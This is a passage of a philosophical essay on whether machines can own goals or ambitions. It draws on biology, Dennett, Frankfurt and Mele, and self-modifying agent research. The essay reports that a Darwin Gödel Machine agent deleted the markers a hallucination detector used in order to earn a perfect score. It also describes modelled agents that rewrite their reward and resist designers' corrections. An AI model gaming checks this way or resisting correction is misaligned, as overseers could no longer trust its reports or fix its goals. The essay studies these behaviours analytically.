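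The traits a process selects for also don't determine what its products will care about. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced Joan, who loves medieval Welsh. Training for task performance might similarly produce a system that cares about its tasks, or about something its trainers never considered. Drexler gives good reason not to expect hunger or a fear of death in a language model. But the wish to prove a theorem is different from these drives, and a person can have it even if it doesn't help her survive.

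### Wanting and needing

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the stronger claim that algorithms "cannot want anything". They argue that having a goal requires wanting to reach it, and that wanting something requires having needs. They then try to explain in biological terms how needs arise.

An organism consists of parts that build and maintain one another. Enzymes, for example, control the chemical reactions in a cell, and those reactions supply the materials for new enzymes. The three authors call this arrangement organisational closure. It lasts only while the organism does physical work to maintain it. If the organism can also regulate its own boundary, it can respond to its surroundings according to whether they are good or bad for it. Even a bacterium can do all this, because none of it requires consciousness or a nervous system.

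An AI agent, by contrast, computes outputs from inputs, and its existence does not depend on producing the right ones. Giving it a body makes no difference. A four-legged robot can learn to walk from the forces on its feet, but its designers decide that walking fast counts as success. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Dan Bruiger (2021) argues that unless an AI maintains itself, its goals can only be those of its programmers. He writes that if someone ordered the chess computer Deep Blue to take over the internet to play better, that would be an insane human decision, not the computer's.

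One claim supporting the biological argument looks wrong. Roli and colleagues say that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so no action comes from the system's own history. But a chess engine that has learned from a million games will respond to a position differently than it did before that training. One could count those games as inputs too, but then an animal's past meals and injuries should also count as inputs to the animal.

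They also argue that only beings with goals can find new uses for things. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts, but nobody can deduce the second use from the first. A program could work it out only if its programmers had already supplied the relevant facts, such as that the block has hard, sharp corners. They apply the same idea to mathematics, where they hold that insights like Andrew Wiles's are not algorithmic. Wiles compared his search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch.

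GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems are hard to reconcile with this view. Roli and colleagues can reply that a program's results may astonish us and still follow deductively from its starting point. But Wiles's theorem also follows deductively from the axioms of mathematics, and if that doesn't count against his insight, it is hard to see why it should count against Astra's. Machines may still want nothing, but these results suggest that wanting is less necessary for discovery than Roli and colleagues believed.

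A larger difficulty is that needs are very different from ambitions. Self-maintenance explains why a fox hunts, but not why anyone would risk her life to climb a mountain, and a bacterium that maintains itself perfectly has no ambitions. Bruiger holds that an agent's only final goal is its own existence, which makes hunger strikes very hard to explain. Roli and colleagues' account is more flexible. They argue that an organism's goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another, so it can acquire new goals. A defender could add that things first matter to a creature because it has needs, and that its later goals develop from there. That is a plausible account of how animals came to care about things, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to come to care.

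Under the biological argument, a machine could also have goals of its own if it had to maintain itself. A welding robot that had to find its own electricity, replace its worn parts and rebuild the equipment that made the replacements would have needs, even though engineers designed it. Roli and colleagues allow that robots built from living cells might be an exception to their argument, and Bruiger quotes two researchers who see no reason in principle why designed organisms could not have the agency that evolved ones do. The welding robot might want electricity without wanting to weld, however. If it welded only to stay supplied, the biological argument would give it goals of its own but not the goal its designers assigned.

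### Goals as the best way to predict behaviour

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system has goals if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can best predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Predicting the move from the physics of the computer's circuits, or from a detailed knowledge of its program, is hopeless in practice.

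Broersen accepts this way of talking as useful for designers, though probably not truthful. Dennett describes the disagreement behind that remark in *True Believers*. Some philosophers think that whether a person has a belief is an objective matter of what is inside him, like whether he has a virus. Others think it depends partly on the person judging, like whether he has style. Dennett wants to keep something from each view. He imagines a Martian who can predict human affairs by calculating the physical details but has no notion of belief or desire. He says, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that an ordinary person's successful predictions would seem marvellous and inexplicable to anyone without that notion. For Dennett, the patterns people pick out by talking of beliefs and desires "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor", and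 someone who ignored them would miss something real.

This account may attribute goals to too many things. Dennett accepts that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat that "wants" the room at 65 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes explaining behaviour by goals only when no single mechanism accounts for it. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. We can explain them together only by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat's behaviour needs no such explanation, because one simple mechanism accounts for all of it.

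By Bennett's test, the welding robot has no goal either, since it only ever corrects the difference between two positions. The chess engine does better on the test because it sacrifices a queen in one game and guards a pawn in the next, and the obvious thing these moves have in common is that each helps it win. Anyone predicting the moves must also attribute the goal of winning to the engine, because its programmers may be mediocre players who would never have thought of the sacrifice. This is a good reply to Broersen's claim that the goal is only ours.

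However, being able to predict an agent's behaviour from a goal does not show whether the goal is the agent's own in the sense that matters for ambition. When a bank clerk with a gun at her back is trying to open the safe, an observer who attributed that goal to her would predict her movements well, but few people would call the goal her own.

### Frankfurt and Mele on what makes a desire one's own

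T. M. Scanlon recalls in *Reasons and Passions* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt revived the question of when a mental state "belongs" to a person. Frankfurt's best-known example, from 1971, is an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him. His wish is a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, Frankfurt says a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing his will into line with these volitions. The unwilling addict fails to do this. Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can reason cleverly about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires leads him to act.

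Frankfurt later required a person to identify with a desire "wholeheartedly", which the philosopher P. S. Greenspan takes to mean that the person has resolved any conflict among their higher-order attitudes. The account is structural, because it depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together at the time. Frankfurt wrote in 2002 that if someone stands wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned.

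In *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) disagrees. He describes a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them, perhaps wholeheartedly. Mele expects most readers to feel that she is not responsible, and the only thing that could excuse her is how she got her new values.

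His account is therefore historical, but it is more lenient towards machines than the obvious history of their goals might suggest. Mele denies that an agent is responsible for an action if his earlier values, which he was responsible for having, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and someone has recently and radically changed his values without his consent, so that only the implanted values could lead him to do otherwise. A responsible agent must lack a history of that kind, but he need not have any particular history. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values already in place and the ability to shed any of them. He is not sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no bar to her values being autonomously hers from her first moment, even though she has done nothing to acquire them.

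Mele's most famous case is closer to that of a machine with a fixed purpose. The goddess Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, so she can assemble a fertilised egg in a woman's womb and know what the resulting man, Ernie, will do. She designs the egg so that he will perform the act that brings the event about. When the day comes, Ernie deliberates rationally, with excellent self-control, and decides that the act is best.

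On Frankfurt's account, the desire can be Ernie's own. Mele's condition about changed values does not exclude him either, since nobody overwrote any values he already had. Many people still feel that Ernie is not free, and Mele uses that reaction to challenge compatibilism, the view that people can act freely in a deterministic universe. If Ernie is not free and does not differ in any relevant way from other people in such a universe, they are not free either.

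John Martin Fischer replies in *Zygote Argument Remixed* with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive a child intending that he should one day perform a certain act. He thinks their intentions have no bearing on whether the man is responsible for that act thirty years later, and that Diana's have none either. Kristin Mickelson considers whether Ernie instead lacks freedom because he did not create himself. Nobody else is self-created either, so if that is enough to take away Ernie's freedom, nobody is free, which is close to Strawson's problem about self-creation.

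### The four machines on both accounts

Frankfurt and Mele were writing mainly about human responsibility, so their accounts have to be extended somewhat to cover the goals of machines. The welding robot has nothing that either would call a desire. The chess engine is at most a wanton, since it pursues one objective and has no attitude towards it.

The simulated arm that picks its own targets is like Frankfurt's wanton, who does not care which of his desires moves him to act. A rule in the arm's program decides which target will guide its movements, which looks a little like a second-order volition. But the rule selects whichever target the arm is getting better at reaching, and nothing in the arm approves or disapproves of being moved by that target.

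The engine that can edit its own objective creates a problem for Frankfurt. Suppose it leaves its three numbers alone, as the finality argument implies it will. It then prefers, in a sense, to go on being moved by the goal of winning, and it has no reservations because it cares about nothing else. Frankfurt can't object that this preference comes entirely from the goal it supports, because he says that causes don't matter. Yet the engine is like an addict who wants to stay addicted only because of the craving. The unwilling addict's verdict on his craving matters because it draws on other things he cares about. Endorsement adds very little unless it is partly independent of the desire it endorses.

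None of the four machines has the history that Mele treats as disqualifying, but they lack values in his sense, which combine a motive to pursue something with a belief that it is good. The chess engine ranks a win above a draw without believing that winning is good. If an engineer changed its numbers overnight, its case would differ from that of the kind woman who woke up ruthless, because the engine was never responsible for the old numbers.

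If a machine had spent years examining and improving its own values, and its makers suddenly replaced them with a new assignment, Mele's reasoning suggests that the new goals would not be its own, although the old ones had been. Designers could therefore deprive a machine of its own goals, which would be impossible if those goals had always belonged to the designers.

### A designed machine and a raised child

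A girl whose parents raised her to win back the family farm did not choose that goal. Someone who says that winning back the farm is her ambition, but that winning can never be a chess engine's ambition, has to explain how the two cases differ.

Origin alone cannot settle whose goal it is, because her parents gave her the goal as deliberately as programmers give one to an engine. Perhaps what matters is how much control they had. Parents can encourage a child and still see her run away to sea, while Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do. An engineer who stores a path in a welding robot has something like Diana's control. The trainers of a large language model have less, although they can test it, reset it and train it again, which parents cannot do with a child. If control is what counts, ownership comes in degrees, and a machine whose trainers could not foresee its goals would own them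 more fully than an obedient robot. It would be odd if careless engineering gave a machine more ownership of its goals. Close friends can also often predict each other's choices, and those choices are still fully their own.

Reflection explains more, because the daughter has other interests that could make her doubt the farm and the engine has none. But reflection doesn't separate people from machines in general, since a machine might acquire it and some people lack it. Bas Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that very young children are wantons on Frankfurt's account. Yet when a toddler keeps trying to climb out of her cot, most people would say that getting out is her own goal rather than her parents'.

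The toddler's case supports the view that ownership of a goal depends on having something at stake. She is bored or lonely in the cot and would be better off out of it. A hungry dog also has something at stake. Neither needs to reflect on its goals for them to be its own. On this view, the chess engine's goal is not its own because the engine is no worse off if it loses, whoever wrote the three numbers.

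But "at stake" can mean at least two things. Roli and colleagues mean that the organism could fall apart if it acts badly. Ambition seldom has much to do with that. A politician who loses an election is disappointed, but his survival isn't threatened. If being able to suffer disappointment is what matters, then whether a machine has anything at stake doesn't depend on whether it can repair itself. Neither Drexler's argument about selection nor Broersen's about search spaces can show whether a machine could be disappointed, and neither can knowing who designed it.

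## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would change its final goal

A machine that can rewrite its own program could in principle drop the goal its designers gave it. According to the finality argument, a rational machine would never do so. Mathematical models help show which machines the argument applies to. Researchers have recently built programs that rewrite large parts of themselves.

Such a program might change how it acts, how it learns or what its objective is. A chess engine that replaces its search method with a faster one changes how it acts. If it starts learning more from its losses than from its wins, it changes how it learns. If it edits the three numbers in its file, it changes its objective. Only an edit to the objective bears directly on choosing ends, because an engine that rewrote just its search method and learning rule would still be playing to win.

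An observer can't always tell these changes apart by watching the agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any way of acting is optimal under some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score whenever the agent acts that way. Someone could therefore describe a new search method as a new objective, just as they could invent a utility function for the welding robot. To know whether the goal has changed, an observer has to know what the agent uses to compare its options.

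### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step, it does something in the world and also picks the program or the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

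total value = *u*<sub>1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*u*<sub>3</sub> + …

If γ is 0.9, for example, a point ten steps from now is worth about a third of a point today.

An agent in this model can make any change to itself at any time, which is more power than a real machine is likely to have. What it does with this power depends on how it values a future in which its program is different. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

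- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts that it will go on acting as it does now even if it changes its program.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but it foresees how the changed program would act.

"Hedonistic" does not mean that the agent feels pleasure, only that it aims at high scores, whatever they are scores for.

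Suppose a machine's utility function counts paperclips, and the machine will make 100 of them if it leaves itself alone. It could instead install a new function that gives 1,000 to every outcome, including one with no paperclips. With that function it would have no reason to make any, and it would make none. (These scores are larger than the model allows, but dividing them all by 1,000 would not affect the comparison.)

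| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its goal | Value it gives to rewriting its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it judges future outcomes by the new goal. The ignorant agent expects to make 100 paperclips whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it has no preference, and it may rewrite the goal by accident and end up making none. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop making paperclips if it rewrote its goal. It judges that outcome by its current goal, which gives no value to a future without paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

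Everitt and colleagues give a similar example about chess. A generally intelligent agent plays through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 in all circumstances by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command and then needs only to make sure that nobody changes the function back. A realistic agent would leave the function alone, because changing it would leave its future self with no reason to play well.

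Designers could build any of these agents without intending to. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to optimise its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to rewrite its goal. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

### What the theorem proves

Everitt and colleagues prove a version of the finality argument for realistic agents. If the agent starts with a program that is optimal by the realistic way of valuing the future, every program it later adopts will choose actions exactly as good as those the original would have chosen, measured by the original utility function. The agent might still rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't adopt a goal that makes it do worse by its old one.

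Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the danger that AI systems will depart from their designers' intentions as they and humanity evolve. Everitt and colleagues note that an earlier proof by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal program never modifies itself. Their theorem covers every optimal program, which matters for safety because nobody can be sure which optimal program an agent will follow.

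The proof requires several assumptions:

- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- It knows what each change to itself would do.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such.
- What it observes does not depend on how it has modified itself.

The last assumption excludes Häggström's example, in which a more powerful AI promises the maximiser a huge heap of paperclips for adopting another goal.

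Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorem is more useful for showing that the finality argument assumes an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current goal. Rationality in the sense of choosing the highest-valued option does not guarantee that a goal will last, because the hedonistic agent is also rational in that sense.

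A supporter of the finality argument could reply that the hedonistic agent's final goal was always a high score, and that counting paperclips was only its first way of getting one. This resembles Häggström's reply about the paperclip maximiser that switches to something worthier. It is more convincing here because the hedonistic agent replaces its utility function without ever reconsidering the rule that makes it seek high scores.

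However, the theorem doesn't answer Totschnig's objection, which concerns goals whose meaning depends on the agent's understanding of the world. In the model, the utility function assigns a number to every possible sequence of actions and observations, so the agent never has to work out what counts as a paperclip. The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent might want its goal to be justified, because its agents value only what their utility functions score.

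Realistic agents also resist changes that most people would welcome. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will try to stop them from correcting it. If its utility function changes as it learns, it will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because a future self with different values would do less to serve its present ones.

This suggests that a realistic agent could have an ambition but would make a poor aspirant in Callard's sense. If it did not yet value music, it would avoid a music appreciation class that might make it care about music, because it would then spend less time on what it values now. It would take the class only if its present utility function favoured learning to love music. Callard's students have something similar, a partial sense that music is worth loving, but a utility function that already scores every outcome cannot easily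 represent a value the agent only partly grasps.

### How goals could drift in imperfect agents

No real machine is likely to maximise expected utility perfectly in a complicated world. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four ways an agent might fall short: it might choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have a utility function slightly different from the correct one, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

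Only imperfect choice makes the possible loss grow over time. Suppose the agent's initial program is worth at most ε less than the best one, judged from the start. By step *t*, the value that the agent stands to lose from then on could be as large as

min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term, 1/(1 − γ), is the most that any agent could obtain, so if the possible loss reaches it, the agent may have lost everything. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.8 at step 21, and the full 10 by step 45.

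The growth comes from discounting. At the first step, a loss that begins at step 45 counts for less than a hundredth of what it counts for at step 45. The agent could therefore adopt a program that makes paperclips perfectly for 44 steps and then stops forever. At the first step, this program is worth about 0.097 less than the best one, which is within the permitted error of 0.1. Someone who still wanted paperclips at step 45 would consider the program a complete failure.

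The other three imperfections do not get worse in this way. An agent that maximises perfectly but has slightly wrong scores will protect those scores from change, so it will keep pursuing the same slightly wrong goal. If each score is off by at most 0.01 and γ is again 0.9, the agent can lose at most 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. Their simple model gives each kind of error a fixed maximum size. Its agents rewrite the programs they use to act, not their utility functions. "Drift" therefore means that an agent's later behaviour serves its original goal less and less well, whether or not anything in the agent represents a new goal.

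The result still weakens the case for expecting a machine to pursue one goal for decades. An ambition may depend on what happens far in the future, and an agent that heavily discounts the future has little reason to be careful about it. Knowing that it makes mistakes might not help the agent, since Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same error. But an agent that drifts has not chosen a new goal. Like Dennis's limited agents, it could lose its old goal without having found anything wrong with it.

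### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for a machine that rewrites itself safely. It can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

The proof requirement makes the Gödel machine very conservative about changing its goal. If it proves that a new search method will win more games, it installs the method. To replace the goal of winning, it would have to prove that doing so would serve that goal. It might manage this in a case like Häggström's, if it could prove that the other AI would keep its promise, but the new goal would then be a means to the old one.

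The requirement also makes the machine very hard to build. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proven to help. For example, giving a programming agent a new tool for testing its code seems useful, but the tool might confuse the agent if its underlying language model learned to work differently. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of Schmidhuber's idea was feasible until powerful agents built on language models arrived.

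### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to an agent's code by experiment instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one simple programming agent, built around a language model, which can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems. It keeps every version that can still edit code, and versions with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to produce the next ones.

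Over 80 rounds, the agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to use a language model to choose the best one. Their success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages.

The SWE-bench Verified figures should be read with some caution. Zhang and colleagues chose this benchmark because human reviewers had judged its problems solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on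 its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

The improvement is more trustworthy than the score, because the first and last agents used the same language model and so both had access to whatever it had memorized in training. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench Verified also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although its evolution had not used those exercises. When the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off.

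The designers fixed the language model, the tests, and the rules for storing versions and choosing which would be used to produce new ones. The system could therefore change how it solved problems and, because rewriting itself was also a programming task, how well it rewrote itself. But it could not change the goal of solving programming problems.

The language model sometimes invented the results of tests it had never run. In a side experiment with a fixed objective, Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this, scoring each agent out of 2. The agent's code put special markers in the logs whenever it really used a tool. A detector, which the agents could not see while rewriting themselves, checked whether the model had imitated these markers in its own text. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites, without making its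 reports any more reliable. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

The agent that removed the markers altered the evidence its scoring rule used, but the rule stayed the same, so the agent did not rewrite its objective. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and note that their theorem does not rule out a realistic chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins. The agent's behavior is evidence that a fixed measure of success can fail to capture what the designers wanted, not that the agent wanted something new.

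### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not rewrite one important part of its method of improvement. It followed a procedure written by people to study its failures and produce instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts. The rewriting part starts with little guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code.

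Hyperagents improved at several kinds of task. The figures below are medians over five runs:

| Task | Starting score | Score after self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot programming exercises | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero at predicting acceptances because it did not give its answers in the required format, so that score exaggerates the gain. On Polyglot, the improvement was comparable to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which its designers built for programming.

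The stronger evidence that hyperagents changed how they learn comes from moving them to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on paper reviewing and robot tasks and had them produce agents for grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. With the rewriting part frozen, their score rose from 0 to 0.630 in 50 rounds, while hyperagents with no earlier practice typically stayed at 0. Transferring only the rewriting part gave nearly the same result, 0.620. Hyperagents had added records of their past scores and notes on what had worked. One hyperagent noted that its last change had made its paper reviews far too lenient.

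The advantage of earlier practice shrank when hyperagents could keep improving their rewriting parts on the new task. After 200 rounds, those with it scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also say their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

The robot task is particularly relevant to goals because the hyperagents wrote objectives. They practised by writing reward functions to train a four-legged robot to walk forward, and then had to write one to make it raise its body as high as possible. A standard reward function that directly measured height scored 0.348. The hyperagents' functions scored slightly higher, at 0.372, and the robot almost always learned to jump. A reward function can therefore differ from the measure of success and still lead to good results on it. But the hyperagents wrote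 these objectives for another learner, and people had chosen height as the measure of success.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the scoring method, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing which versions produced new ones. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and partly to stop hyperagents from cheating on the tests. They write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", and suggest that later systems could modify more of their own evaluation.

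Everitt's model shows why it would be difficult to let a system change its own scoring method safely. If each new version could supply its own method, the system would immediately adopt a version that gave itself the maximum score for everything, as the hedonistic agent would. If the old method had to approve any new one, the system would behave more like the realistic agent and would tend to accept only changes that served its existing objective. Neither arrangement would let the system judge its objective inadequate.

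Related systems also mostly change how they pursue their goals. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants look promising as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. Both pursue better performance on tasks that people chose. Experiments like these don't test the finality argument, because their designers prevented the systems from changing the objective.

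### Ambition without self-modification

Humans have ambitions without being able to edit their goals directly, as a self-modifying machine might. Everitt and colleagues observe that people could in principle modify the circuitry of their own brains, but currently have the technology for only crude changes. Joan could not rewire her brain, but she devoted thirty years to medieval Welsh and could still have lost interest and taken up something else. So even if ambition requires being able to give up one's goal, a machine may not need to be able to edit its objective.

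If people modify themselves by studying, practising and forming habits, then a chess engine that learns from a million games also modifies itself, and the requirement excludes very little. In Everitt's model, ordinary learning is not self-modification, because the agent keeps the same overall rule for turning its experience into actions.

A machine with an unchanging rule of this kind could still give up a goal. If it had several goals and could use them to criticise one another, it might abandon a project after years of experience without changing its code, and that would satisfy Deutsch's requirement.

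Self-modification is even less necessary for ambition if steadily pursuing a large goal is enough. Imagine two of Omohundro's chess robots, both realistic agents in Everitt's sense. Only one has permission to edit its utility function. For forty years, both study chess, earn money for better computers and look for stronger opponents. By the theorem, the robot with permission never changes its goal. The permission makes no difference to what it does, so it would be odd to say that only this robot has an ambition.

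A defender of the requirement might answer that the robot with permission to change its goal chooses to keep it, while the other has no choice. But if an engineer changed the first robot's goal to losing at chess, it would protect that goal just as firmly.

### Self-modification without ambition

Being able to rewrite one's objective is not enough for ambition either. A chess engine could replace its scores for a win, a draw and a loss with random numbers every midnight. It might play for draws on Monday because a draw has the highest score, then give away its queen on Tuesday because a loss does. This engine changes its objective more freely than any person could, and its designers can't predict what it will pursue next. But it keeps each objective for only a day and never has a reason for replacing one with another.

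If the engine drew new numbers only once every forty years, it might happen to spend forty years trying to beat the best players in the world. Some people would then say it had an ambition. If they were right, the ambition would consist of the long, difficult pursuit, so the engine would have it just as much if a programmer had typed in the same numbers.

Requiring that the agent rewrite its objective for a reason may not be enough. The hedonistic agent has a reason, because it will score higher afterwards, but its new objective gives every outcome the highest score, so no outcome is hard for it to achieve. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving high scores, although it might equally not care whether anyone switched it off. If it did fight to survive, it would have a difficult goal again, but it would have acquired that goal as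 a by-product of making success easy.

The random engine and the hedonistic agent both lack a reason to think that their old goal was not worth pursuing. People get such reasons from other things they care about. The girl who took up chess to beat her brother, for example, found that she preferred strange positions to easy wins. A machine with access to its own code could act on a reason like hers, but it would first need to care about something besides winning.

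## Whether open-ended learning produces new ends or only new means

The simulated robot arm that picks its own targets may push blocks at first and stack them later. If these targets are new ends, a machine can come to pursue things for their own sake that nobody assigned to it. But if they are only means to an end that the designers built in, the arm is more like the chess engine than it seems.

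### Two definitions of open-endedness

Researchers call this kind of learning open-ended, but they rarely define the term. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues report in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022. They propose that an observer considers a process open-ended if, no matter how long it has run, it will later produce something new to that observer. The new things might be goals, reward functions or ways of behaving. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because otherwise it would eventually stop producing new ones.

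Sigaud and colleagues are mainly interested in agents whose reward depends on the goal they are currently pursuing. They distinguish three kinds by where the goals come from:

- An extrinsic agent receives its goals from outside, usually from its environment.
- An autotelic agent generates its goals entirely by itself.
- A teachable agent generates goals, but others can influence which ones by giving demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback.

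Autotelic agents generally find new goals among the things they have already done. If a robot arm accidentally knocks a block off the table, it can add "block on the floor", a goal its designers never gave it, to its list of targets and then practise knocking the block off on purpose.

Sigaud and colleagues warn that generating one's own goals does not make an agent open-ended, because it "may always sample from the same limited set of goals". A robot arm that forever chose between pushing, stacking and sliding blocks would be autotelic, meaning that it generates its own goals, but not open-ended. Even an endless supply of goals may not be very interesting, as when an agent sets out to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12. Sigaud and colleagues call a problem first-order if all its goals come from one space, such as numbers to count to, and second-order if the process also keeps producing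 new spaces. The arm would face a second-order problem if it went from arranging blocks to making sounds with them, and then kept moving on to new kinds of goal.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that an observer must be able to learn from what the system produces. They write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error an observer makes when she has seen everything up to time *t* and tries to predict what the system will produce at time *T*. E stands for the average over chance events. A system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

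- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ for which E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A Go player who has studied the first ten versions of a program still in training might wrongly predict 30% of version 20's moves and 45% of version 40's, so the later version is more novel to her. If studying five more versions reduces her error for version 20 to 20%, she is learning. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer knows that every pattern is equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

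Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended. It kept playing in new ways that surprised experts, who improved by studying them. But AlphaGo's goal was always to win at Go, so a system can meet their definition by producing new means without any new ends.

Both definitions also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering would find them new and instructive, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. Judging discoveries relative to an observer is sensible, but the student and the alien could disagree about whether the system is open-ended while agreeing about what it is trying to do.

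Real systems also tend to stop producing anything new. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variants, yet its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) therefore treats open-endedness as a continuum and also places language models with added memory on it.

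### Choosing tasks by learning progress

An autotelic agent needs a way to choose among its possible targets. If it always chose the one it was best at, it would repeat easy tasks forever. If it chose the one it was worst at, it might spend its life trying to predict static. Many researchers instead use learning progress, an idea that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, one of Sigaud's co-authors, developed with two colleagues in 2007. In its simplest form:

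progress = earlier error − recent error

Suppose the arm has tried three tasks and recorded how often it failed:

| Task | Earlier error | Recent error | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Put the red block on the blue one | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Build a tower of five blocks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The arm practises putting the red block on the blue one. Its error falls to 0.25, then to 0.20, and stays there. Because progress has stopped, the arm tries its other tasks again. It now places blocks more steadily, so its error on the tower falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and the tower becomes its new target.

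The same rule picks the arm's tasks throughout, although someone watching would see the arm master one skill and move on to a harder one, much like Burton's ambitious character. The arm cannot decide that stacking is a waste of time, or that the tower is worth building even though the work is going badly.

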